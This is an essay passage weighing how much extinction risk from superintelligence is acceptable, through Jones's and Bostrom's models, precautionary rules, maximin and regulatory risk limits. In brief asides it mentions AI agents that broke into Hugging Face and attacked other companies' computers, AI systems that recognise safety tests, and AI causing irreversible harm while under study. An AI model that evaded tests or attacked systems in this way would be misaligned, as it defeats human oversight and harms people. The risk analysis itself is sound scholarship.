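### The people who come later

In the first model, future people don't affect the answer, because the discount rate cancels out. In the second, they affect it only through r. Lowering the discount rate gives them more weight, and the result surprised Jones. He reduced ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, again with γ = 2 and infinite wealth. The acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on mortality, because the lost future counts for more, but it rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves mortality.

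The second result comes partly from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and his planner counts the welfare of all the extra people. He also offers a simpler case in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespan. A planner who didn't discount the future would then accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. That is less extreme than 91%, but the planner still treats longer lives as a full substitute for the existence of other people.

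Some people who care about the future would reject that exchange. For an AI that raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, harsimony replaced Jones's treatment of population with several others. The acceptable risk was 52% when the planner valued every additional person equally, 36% when extra people mattered less as the population grew, and 8% in a still more cautious version. These rough calculations show that a preference about population size can matter as much as a preference about money.

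Jones also treats a certainty that 10% of people will die as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone will. Each person's risk of dying is the same in both cases, but many people, like Parfit, think extinction would be much worse because nobody would be left to recover. Anyone who agrees should accept less risk than Jones's figures allow. Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence, by contrast, can be run counting only people alive now.

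### Optimistic growth and invented risks

Jones chose a high growth rate so as not to understate AI's benefits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he is less optimistic about the next few decades, arguing that the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest of production. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so even an infinite supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) finds his reasons for expecting a slow start persuasive.

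Slower growth would weaken the case for taking risks now. If AI brought 5% growth instead of 10%, a yearly risk of 1% would be too high under the first model, whatever the coefficient of risk aversion. The danger might also arrive before the growth. Jones points out that damaging one link in a chain can have severe effects, so an AI that was superhuman only at software could do great harm by attacking banks or a virology laboratory long before it made people much richer.

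The yearly risks of 1% and 2% are, in Jones's words, "completely made up". *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) adds that Jones's work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If it might leave them alone, the right value of δ is the chance of misalignment multiplied by the chance that misalignment leads to extinction. That would lower δ without changing the formula.

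Actual estimates of the risk lead to very different choices. Hubinger's estimate of about 1% a year happens to match Jones's first hypothetical value. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, it allows four and a half years of AI. Experts in the 2022 tournament estimated about 0.04% a year, which would allow 36 years and a total risk of 1.4%.

In the second model, a one-off risk of 3% would be acceptable for growth alone if γ is 2, but not if it is 3. Hubinger's 10% would be acceptable only if AI also greatly extended people's lives and there were no safer way to get the same benefit. Irving's 50% would be too high at either level of risk aversion, even if AI halved mortality and made everyone infinitely rich.

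## Does the answer depend on whose lives count?

In 2003, Bostrom argued that a small cut in the risk of extinction would be worth waiting millions of years for. In 2026, he argued that people alive today could expect to live longer if somebody built superintelligence fairly soon, even at a high risk that it would kill them all. His conclusions about delay seem to conflict because the first argument takes the impersonal view, which counts possible future people, and the second takes the person-affecting view, which leaves them out.

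### Ten million years of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with an argument for developing technology quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible seems to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technology.

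But extinction would be a far greater loss than delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while realistic delays last years or decades. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of it. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point saves 1% of it in expectation, or ten million years. On these numbers, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in 100 million.

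This argument doesn't work on the person-affecting view, as Bostrom pointed out at the time. If only existing people count, extinction is bad because it cuts perhaps 40 years from each of their lives. Slow progress is also bad, because these people may die of old age before medicine can save them. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the two dangers against each other, as Bostrom did 23 years later.

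### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for severe heart disease, and rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette. The surgery might kill the patient immediately, but the patient will die of the disease without it, and a successful operation would add many years of life. About 170,000 people die every day, and without much better medicine everyone now alive will die too.

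He supposes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, its medicine might give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at launch, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

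This is true for any x below 97%.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that 97% is only the risk below which launching now would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions. He does not conclude that a risk that high would be acceptable. The model ignores how the extra years are distributed and treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. It also compares only launching now with never launching, which leaves out the option of waiting until a launch would be safer.

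One reader pointed out that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that killing people on purpose may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. The reader also argued that a 97% chance of extinction is worse than killing 97% of people, because the surviving 3% could have children. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival has reason to agree.

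### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets people choose the launch date. It uses these quantities:

- m₀, the yearly death rate before launch, which is 1/40
- m₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400
- p₀, the transition risk if people launched today
- k, the rate at which safety research lowers that risk

If people launch after t years, the average person can expect to live for

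E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))/m₁

The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving until launch, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, compare the gain and loss from waiting one more year when the risk has reached p. Safety research lowers the risk by about kp. The average person has a chance m₀ of dying during the year, but this costs them the 1,400 years only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m₀(1 − p). The year of waiting is also a year of life, worth 1/1,400 of the prize, or m₁. Waiting therefore pays as long as

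kp + m₁ > m₀(1 − p)

which is the same as

p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

If k is 10% a year, the cutoff is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. At a risk of 50%, waiting another year lowers the risk by about five percentage points but loses only 1.25, so people should wait. At a risk of 10%, waiting another year lowers it by about one point but loses 2.25, so they should launch. Starting from 50%, the risk takes about nine and a half years to fall to the cutoff.

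The appendix to Bostrom's paper uses the same formula with a slightly different rate. He assumes the risk falls by a tenth each year, so k is −ln(0.9), or 10.5%. The cutoff is then 18.6% and the wait is 9.4 years, which matches his published table.

Waiting nine and a half years to launch the AI would raise life expectancy from 700 years to about 900. But about a fifth of the people now alive would die before the launch, and the rest would still face a 19% chance that the AI would kill them. On the person-affecting view, the AI should be launched at that point because any further delay would let more people die of ordinary causes than it saved.

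The best delay also depends on how quickly safety improves. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, people should launch immediately, because waiting barely lowers the risk. If it falls by 50% a year, they should wait 3.9 years, and if it falls by 90% a year, 1.7 years. If the risk never falls, k is zero and the cutoff is 97% again. On the person-affecting view, then, the value of a delay depends on how much safety research lowers the risk in that time.

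### Discounting and caution

Bostrom's simplest timing model treats a year of life in the distant future as just as valuable as next year. He then changes this and other assumptions one at a time, keeping each change as he adds the next. These are the best waits when the risk falls by a tenth each year:

| Assumptions | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest model | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
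| Future years discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after success is also twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are also averse to risk | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years has a modest effect on these waits but greatly lowers the 97% figure. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the shorter one, and the highest risk worth taking in a choice between now and never falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring as much about their lives in the year 3000 as about their lives next year.

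If life after success were twice as good, the 44% would rise to 72%. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

Bostrom bases his estimates of risk aversion on studies of how people value extra years of life. At his middle estimate, a person would risk death to double their remaining years only if the chance of success were above about 60%. Many people would probably want better odds.

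The assumptions matter more when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once in the first and third versions of the model, wait 29 years in the second, and wait 4.4 years in the fourth. Bostrom advises readers not to focus too much on the exact numbers.

### The old, the sick and the young

Using an average life expectancy of 40 years hides a conflict between people of different ages. Suppose again that the risk is 50% and k is 10%. The cutoff is about 50% for someone with ten years left to live, who should want a launch almost immediately, and about 14% for someone with 60 years left, who should want to wait 13 years.

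Some philosophers hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average.

The opposite conclusion follows if about 70 years is a full life and further years add little. The young would then be worse off, because they haven't yet had their 70 years and an early launch might kill them before they do. Bostrom acknowledges that this would justify a much longer wait, but he rejects the premise. He suspects that long lives seem unappealing because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over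 would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but we can infer little from it about how much anyone would value their 900th year.

### Fast to the harbour, slow to the dock

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then perhaps pause before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them.

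In one of his examples, developers need five years to reach that point, and the risk falls by 5% a year in the meantime. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is about 16 months. If developers could also speed up the first stage, they should skip the five years, pause for the same 16 months, and launch with a risk of about 26%. If the risk starts at 80%, they should take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2 years.

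The case for hurrying depends on the burst of progress at the start of the pause, and Bostrom chose the rates of progress as illustrations. His model also counts the danger from AI only at the moment of launch. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, and a much more capable system might do irreversible harm while researchers were studying it. If so, pausing after such a system is built would be less safe than the model implies, and the years before it is built would be more valuable.

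In another version, developers test the system as they improve it, launching sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. This works better than fixing the launch date in advance, provided the people in charge will act on bad results. It would work less well if the AI could recognise the tests, as some current systems can. Bostrom also lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

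### If the long lives never come

Throughout these calculations, a successful launch is certain to give everyone far longer lives. A superintelligence that killed nobody might still fail to stop ageing, or its owners might keep the treatment for themselves. The next table shows how much this matters, with k at 10% and no discounting:

| What a successful launch brings | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Risk at which to stop waiting | Wait if the risk today is 50% |
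|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years for certain | 97% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| A 10% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 77% | 15% | 12 years |
| 60 years for certain | 33% | 7% | 20 years |
| A 1% chance of 1,400 years, otherwise 40 | 25% | 5% | 23 years |

Someone who doubts that the treatments will work, or that most people will receive them, should therefore want to wait longer. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined a future in which only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received the treatments. That would raise average life expectancy by less than five hours, so almost no risk would be worth taking for it.

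Bostrom replied to another reader that he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk from AI is high. His paper also considers a gain of only 20 years, which gives the 33% in the table. He doesn't estimate how likely such long lives are.

Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. If it cut the death rate to a tenth of today's, the formula's cutoff would fall from 19% to under 2%, and the wait when risk starts at 50% would grow to 34 years. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would justify a much longer delay, but notes that progress against ageing has been slow. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, which he counts as another reason to pause late rather than early. Some readers complained that he never estimates the chance of a breakthrough, although his conclusions depend heavily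 on it.

### Children, and the survival of humanity

Existing people care about more than how long they will live. Jan Kulveit, whose work on gradual disempowerment came up earlier, objects that the calculation leaves out that parents want their children to have happy lives and that many people don't want the world to end. Even the person-affecting view can count these wishes, because the people who have them are alive now.

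Bostrom replies that concern within families runs in both directions. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. That is plausible for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover the children and grandchildren people still hope to have. Bostrom accepts that the wish for humanity to survive needs a separate analysis, which he hasn't done.

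In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström finds this omission hard to excuse. He has written about AI risk for years, admires Bostrom's earlier work, and cares about future generations. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and postponing the impersonal one. He also doubts that people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's paper in return for a thousand years of life.

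Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where Bostrom posted the paper, argues that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's existence on a slim hope of immortality. The table above supports his argument. If medieval rulers had been offered a 1% chance of 1,400-year lives, now or never, then under the simple model they should have accepted up to a 25% chance of extinction. Most people alive today would presumably be glad that the rulers had refused.

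Whether people care strongly about humanity's survival is partly a factual question. Habryka suggests asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He is confident they would call it a catastrophe, even though it wouldn't shorten anyone's life. But a commenter cited a survey by the psychologist Stefan Schubert and his colleagues, in which people who were asked in the simplest way did not find extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom adds that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste safely. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all.

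Even a little concern for future generations changes the best launch date considerably. Another commenter reran Bostrom's simplest timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for their sake. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people do best to wait eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%.

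Bostrom says the person-affecting view may deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each plausible moral theory is represented, but he doesn't claim that the view is correct. If the impersonal view also has votes, the launch date it supports matters too.

### A launch date for humanity as a whole

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, asks when launching superintelligence would give humanity the best chance of surviving permanently. The trade-off has the same form as in Bostrom's model, but the background risk is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, such as engineered diseases, rather than the yearly chance that a person dies. Binder assumes that a successful launch would end those dangers.

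If the background risk is b a year, waiting pays as long as the transition risk is above b/(b + k). Binder's example has a background risk of 0.1% a year and a transition risk that falls by 10% a year, which gives a cutoff of about 1%. The person-affecting cutoff at the same rate of safety progress was 19%. The difference is clear when both formulas start from the experts' 3%, Hubinger's 10% and Irving's 50%, treated here as the risk of launching today:

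| Risk today | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 11 years |
| 10% | None | 23 years |
| 50% | 9.5 years | 39 years |

The two views differ most when the risk is moderate. If the risk is 50%, a delay of many years is best on both views. If it is 10%, launching at once is best on the person-affecting view, while waiting for more than two decades is best on the impersonal view. Well over half of the people now alive would die during a 39-year wait.

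The impersonal answer depends heavily on the yearly risk of existential catastrophes that don't involve AI, which nobody can measure well. Ord's estimates imply about 0.07% a year, close to Binder's figure. If the true rate is only 0.001%, the cutoff falls to 1 in 10,000, and the best wait from a starting risk of 50% is 85 years.

Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also worries that governments and companies would accept larger risks because they care most about their own survival. By the same formula, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at a risk of about 9%.

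### When every century is dangerous

Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the argument that AI will seek power, has also challenged the idea that preventing extinction has astronomical value. If the risk of extinction is high in every century, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this one. Preventing a single catastrophe is then worth much less than Bostrom's 2003 argument suggests.

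Suppose that each century of human life has the same value v and that the chance of extinction in each century is r. The expected value of humanity's future, if it is certain to survive the present century, is

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

If r is 20%, humanity can expect to last five centuries, including this one. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is then worth 1% of five centuries, or five years, compared with Bostrom's figure of ten million years. Removing all of this century's risk is worth r × v/r = v, or one century, whatever the value of r.

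This is awkward for people who believe both that the risk of extinction is very high and that preventing it is overwhelmingly important. The two beliefs are compatible if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk fell to one in a million per century once people had survived the arrival of superintelligence. Humanity could then expect to last about 100 million years, so making survival one percentage point more likely would add about a million expected years. Binder assumes that a successful launch ends the other dangers, which would have this effect. But the risk would have to fall very far and stay low for an extremely long time, and Thorstad thinks people need strong reasons to believe that it will.

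On his argument, future generations would still account for most of what is at stake, but the medical benefits of faster development would no longer be negligible by comparison. If eight billion people are alive at any time and the risk of extinction is 20% each century, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to an expected loss of about 40 billion years of human life. Only about three billion of those years belong to people alive now.

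### Who agreed to the operation?

Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper for never mentioning consent, which a surgeon needs from a patient however good the odds are. He concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

Bostrom hasn't answered Häggström directly in that discussion, but he did respond when Kulveit complained that the analysis gave the patient no say. He pointed out that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from knowing the odds, and that people can study the consequences of a launch date without settling who should choose it. He also expects the real decision-making process to be far from ideal. His response is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result.

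The comparison with surgery fails here because eight billion patients would share one operation, and many of them are healthy. A majority vote to launch would risk the lives of everyone who voted against it. A vote to wait would also harm people who hadn't agreed to it, since some of the sick would die before a treatment arrived. The survivors could vote later to end the wait, but nobody could reverse extinction. Even so, a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old who agreed on every probability might vote differently, and one of them would have to accept the other's choice.

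## How should we decide when the probability is unknown?

Jones's and Bostrom's models both need a figure for the risk, but informed people can't agree on one. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they can't. *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on regulation, treats horrific harm from AI within the next 50 years as uncertainty. According to the essay, the chance might be 10% or 60%, and there is no sound basis for choosing between them.

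Other writers reject the distinction because people have to act anyway. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that a pedestrian at a crossing has to decide, and that stepping off the kerb amounts to a judgement that the danger is small. The Keynes essay answers that its author's two Labradors also behave as if they had worked out the odds of being hit by a car, but that this doesn't make their odds reliable.

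Uncertainty about a probability usually has limits. Officials might agree that the chance of a disaster lies between 1% and 5% but have no idea where in that range it falls. A decision rule that leads to the same choice across the whole range would let them act without settling the figure first.

### Better safe than sorry

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes an excuse for doing nothing but leaves open how much to do. The stronger Wingspread statement of 1998 calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go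 ahead.

The Rio wording is about the environment, so lawyers disagree about whether anything like it covers AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat of extinction from AI could in theory require precautionary regulation under international law because the science is unsettled. It criticizes opponents of regulation for using the same uncertainty as a reason to ignore the threat.

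The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under the first, when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. Under the second, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, they should take special precautions against the worst cases when a catastrophe is possible. Human extinction qualifies under both principles, but regulators still need a way to decide how much to pay.

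### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the second, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, you would choose the second. You might prefer the first if you knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million, but in Gardiner's example you know nothing about the odds.

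John Rawls, the philosopher who made the rule famous, thought it reasonable only when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and the alternatives include outcomes that one could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, or people would have to guard against every imaginable disaster.

People could hardly accept extinction. But many people care a great deal about what they might gain from AI, especially those with a disease it might cure. Rawls's second condition is therefore much closer to holding for a delay of a few months than for a permanent ban. Maximin may not even favour a ban, because an engineered disease that superintelligence would have stopped could still cause extinction. Banning superintelligence and building it would then have the same worst outcome, and people would need probabilities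 to choose between them.

The rule could also bankrupt anyone who followed it consistently. *'We simply do not know'* imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious dangers that have up to a 90% chance of happening. If it spent everything on eliminating the first catastrophe, it would have nothing left for the rest. The essay also notes that philosophers once applied maximin to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that both examples now look badly dated.

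In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but finds it attractive in some conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then give the same advice. The Keynes essay suggests roughly comparing how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives with how much people lose by avoiding it, which doesn't require exact probabilities. It favors strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

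### The value of waiting for a test

Waiting is often valuable because people can use what they learn in the meantime. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this for land development that would permanently destroy a natural area. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using plans for a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Even a planner who doesn't mind taking risks will destroy the forest too often if they replace each unknown quantity with its average, because the average leaves out the chance to learn more before the trees are cut.

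The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose a safe system is worth 100 points if a company deploys it now and 90 if it waits a year. An unsafe system costs 1,000 points, and nobody can undo the harm. Never deploying is worth zero. If there is a 5% chance that the system is unsafe, deploying it now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45

That is better than nothing, so a company choosing only between deploying now and never deploying would deploy now. But suppose a test that shows for certain whether the system is safe will be ready in a year. The company could then deploy the system only if it passed, which is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. The next table varies the danger and the quality of the test, assuming that safe systems always pass.

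| Chance the system is unsafe | Share of unsafe systems the test catches | Deploy now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 94.5 | 89.6 |
| 5% | 100% | 45 | 85.5 |
| 5% | 50% | 45 | 60.5 |
| 5% | 10% | 45 | 40.5 |
| 10% | 100% | −10 | 81 |

Let p be the chance that the system is unsafe and d the share of unsafe systems that the test catches. Waiting is better than deploying now when

d × p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 10

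The left side is the harm that the test prevents, and the right side is the benefit lost during the year. With a perfect test, waiting is the better choice at any risk above about 1%, so people who put the risk at 2% and people who put it at 50% can agree to wait. At a risk of 5%, the test has to catch at least 19% of unsafe systems to be worth the delay. In the last row, waiting turns a project that people should reject into one worth pursuing.

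A real test might be much worse than this. If dangerous systems are good at recognising tests, it will miss the systems that matter most. People may also learn more by using a technology than by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both kinds of learning and favours limits that adapt as people learn. In its account, restraint now preserves the option of stopping later. But the paper judges in hindsight that the pause proposed in 2023 was premature, because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm and building it had taught people a great deal. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. In any case, a good outcome doesn't prove that pausing would have been a mistake, just as a year without a fire doesn't prove that buying insurance was a mistake.

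Waiting can lose its value when a rival won't wait. Suppose another company is certain to deploy an equally untested system this year, and will take the whole benefit if it deploys first. The first company can expect 95 − 50 points if it deploys before its rival and 0 − 50 if it waits. The expected loss of 50 is the same either way, so deploying first is better by 95 points however terrible the disaster would be. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that greater danger doesn't deter rivals who are already racing. But the risk cancels only if one company's restraint doesn't make a disaster less likely. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which rivals who choose before the race starts can both hold back, provided that the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first.

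### Adopting a technology slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a more gradual choice, in which industries can adopt a new technology at different times while society slowly learns whether it has disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, every industry using the technology suffers, and some can't go back to their old technology. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that none will happen.

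In a simple case where both technologies are equally well suited to every industry, an industry should adopt the new one when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the outputs of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, λ is the chance that it strikes in a given year, and η is the chance that the industry is then stuck with the new technology. Damage is δ times the new technology's output, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain from adopting. The bracket is the cost of being stuck forever, which includes the lost output of the old technology and the net damage from the new one.

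In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the industries that have adopted the technology would be stuck with it, and damage ranges from one to five times output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 8%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, the formula implies that only about 3% of industries should have adopted it by then, and about three quarters after 40 years.

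Faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption. If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, only about 30% of industries should have adopted it after 40 years, and the last should wait almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons: a technology that improves quickly also becomes more harmful in a disaster, and a short delay loses little of the technology's total value when most of its benefits lie far in the future. This result requires the damage to be larger than the benefit. In industries where the damage would be small, faster growth favours faster adoption.

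Companies adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. In another example, the damage is four times a company's output, but the company bears only half of it. By the same formula, the last industries would adopt after about 30 years at the lower growth rate and 40 at the higher one, instead of 43 and 59. Taxes that reflect the danger in each industry could correct this. A cruder remedy is to bar the most dangerous industries from using the technology until it has a longer safety record.

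The model fits recoverable disasters better than extinction. In the model, slow adoption helps because industries that have kept the old technology can carry on after a disaster, but no industry would survive extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same rate however few industries use the technology, so slow adoption never delays learning. They acknowledge that early use could instead teach people how to use it safely, or could make a disaster more likely. They chose the 20% by doubling a figure for existential risk from a 2022 survey of AI researchers, to include lesser harms as well.

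### When precaution forbids everything

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong versions of the principle lead "in no directions at all". A rule against doing anything that could cause serious harm would forbid companies to launch superintelligence, but it would also forbid governments to delay it, because people would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. People who apply the principle only to launching AI leave out the dangers of delay.

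The objection defeats the Wingspread version if people apply that version consistently. It is much weaker against the Rio version, which asks only for cost-effective measures, because people can count the harm from delay among the costs. They can also calculate how large the risk would have to be for a delay to break even, saving as many lives as it loses. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all of the world's 60 million or so yearly deaths from the day of its launch. If we count only people now alive, a one-year delay that eliminated the risk of extinction would break even at a risk of 0.75%. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, it would break even at 7.5%.

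Also, a delay keeps options open only if people can end it. A treaty that could be repealed only with every country's consent might outlast the reasons for it, and the people who died in the meantime would have suffered an irreversible harm too.

### Pascal's mugging

The other main objection is that tiny probabilities of vast losses could dominate every decision. Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a story about Blaise Pascal. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a reward in return. Suppose the reward is a thousand quadrillion days of happy life, and Pascal thinks there is a one in a quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver it. The expected gain is a thousand happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth to him. If Pascal lowers his estimate of the probability, the mugger can make up for it by promising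 a larger reward.

A 1% or 10% chance of extinction is nothing like this. People insure their homes against fires that have well under a 1% chance of happening in a given year. The stakes don't have to be astronomical to justify prevention either. Even a 1 in 20 million risk of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 400 expected deaths. At $10 million a life, preventing them would be worth $4 billion. That is a large sum, but governments routinely make decisions of this kind.

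The objection is much stronger against arguments that combine a tiny change in the risk with an enormous future. Suppose a campaign lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. In expectation, that saves eight of the people now alive, but a million lives if humanity's future contains a quadrillion people. Nobody could tell whether the campaign had lowered the risk by one in a billion or raised it by the same amount. Phillips-Robins prefers cost-benefit analysis to the precautionary principle, but advises agencies in such cases not to rely on numbers alone and to explain their reasoning in words. Phillips-Robins also opposes ignoring a risk merely because it falls below an arbitrary cutoff.

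A figure of 1% doesn't answer the objection unless there are reasons for it. If the mugger insisted that his chance of paying was 1%, Pascal would want to know why. People who give such figures for extinction from AI can at least point to agents that have already attacked other companies' computers and to physically possible ways of killing everyone. These reasons don't prove that the figure is right, but they are enough to make extinction from AI a credible threat in Gardiner's sense.

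### The limits for reactors and aircraft

Regulators already set limits on how likely some disasters may be. Under US Nuclear Regulatory Commission guidelines, severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radiation should be ten times rarer. Britain's Health and Safety Executive holds that an industrial site should expose no member of the public to a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000. The next table compares these limits with estimates of the chance of extinction from AI, each spread evenly over the years it covers.

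| Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Severe core damage, US guideline for each reactor | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large early release of radiation, US guideline for each reactor | 1 in 100,000 |
| Death of a member of the public, British limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters in 2022 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Extinction from AI, experts in 2022 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Extinction from AI, Hubinger of Anthropic in 2026 | 1 in 100 |

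Hubinger's estimate of the risk AI poses to each person is a hundred times the British limit, while the superforecasters' estimate is within it. Aviation rules are stricter, requiring that any single failure that would destroy an airliner have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. Hubinger's estimate is equivalent to about one in 900,000 per hour, roughly a thousand times as high.

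Even the limits proposed for AI are loose by these standards. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, a cap of 1% existential risk per month for each leading company. One company at that limit would create an 11% risk over a year, and three would create about 30% between them. The cap may still be strict compared with the danger the group expects. In a scenario Gan builds from the group's judgements, the final AI system would exceed the cap about 57 times over if safety research gave no protection.

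The comparison leaves out how people arrive at the numbers. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk by testing valves and pumps and studying decades of operating records, while the figures for AI are personal judgements. Hubinger was giving his own view, not a company's official safety assessment. The danger from AI may also come mostly at launch, not evenly over the years. None of these limits fully accounts for harms and benefits. Strict rules for reactors, for example, can cause deaths if they lead a country to burn more coal, whose smoke kills far more people than nuclear power does for the same amount of electricity.

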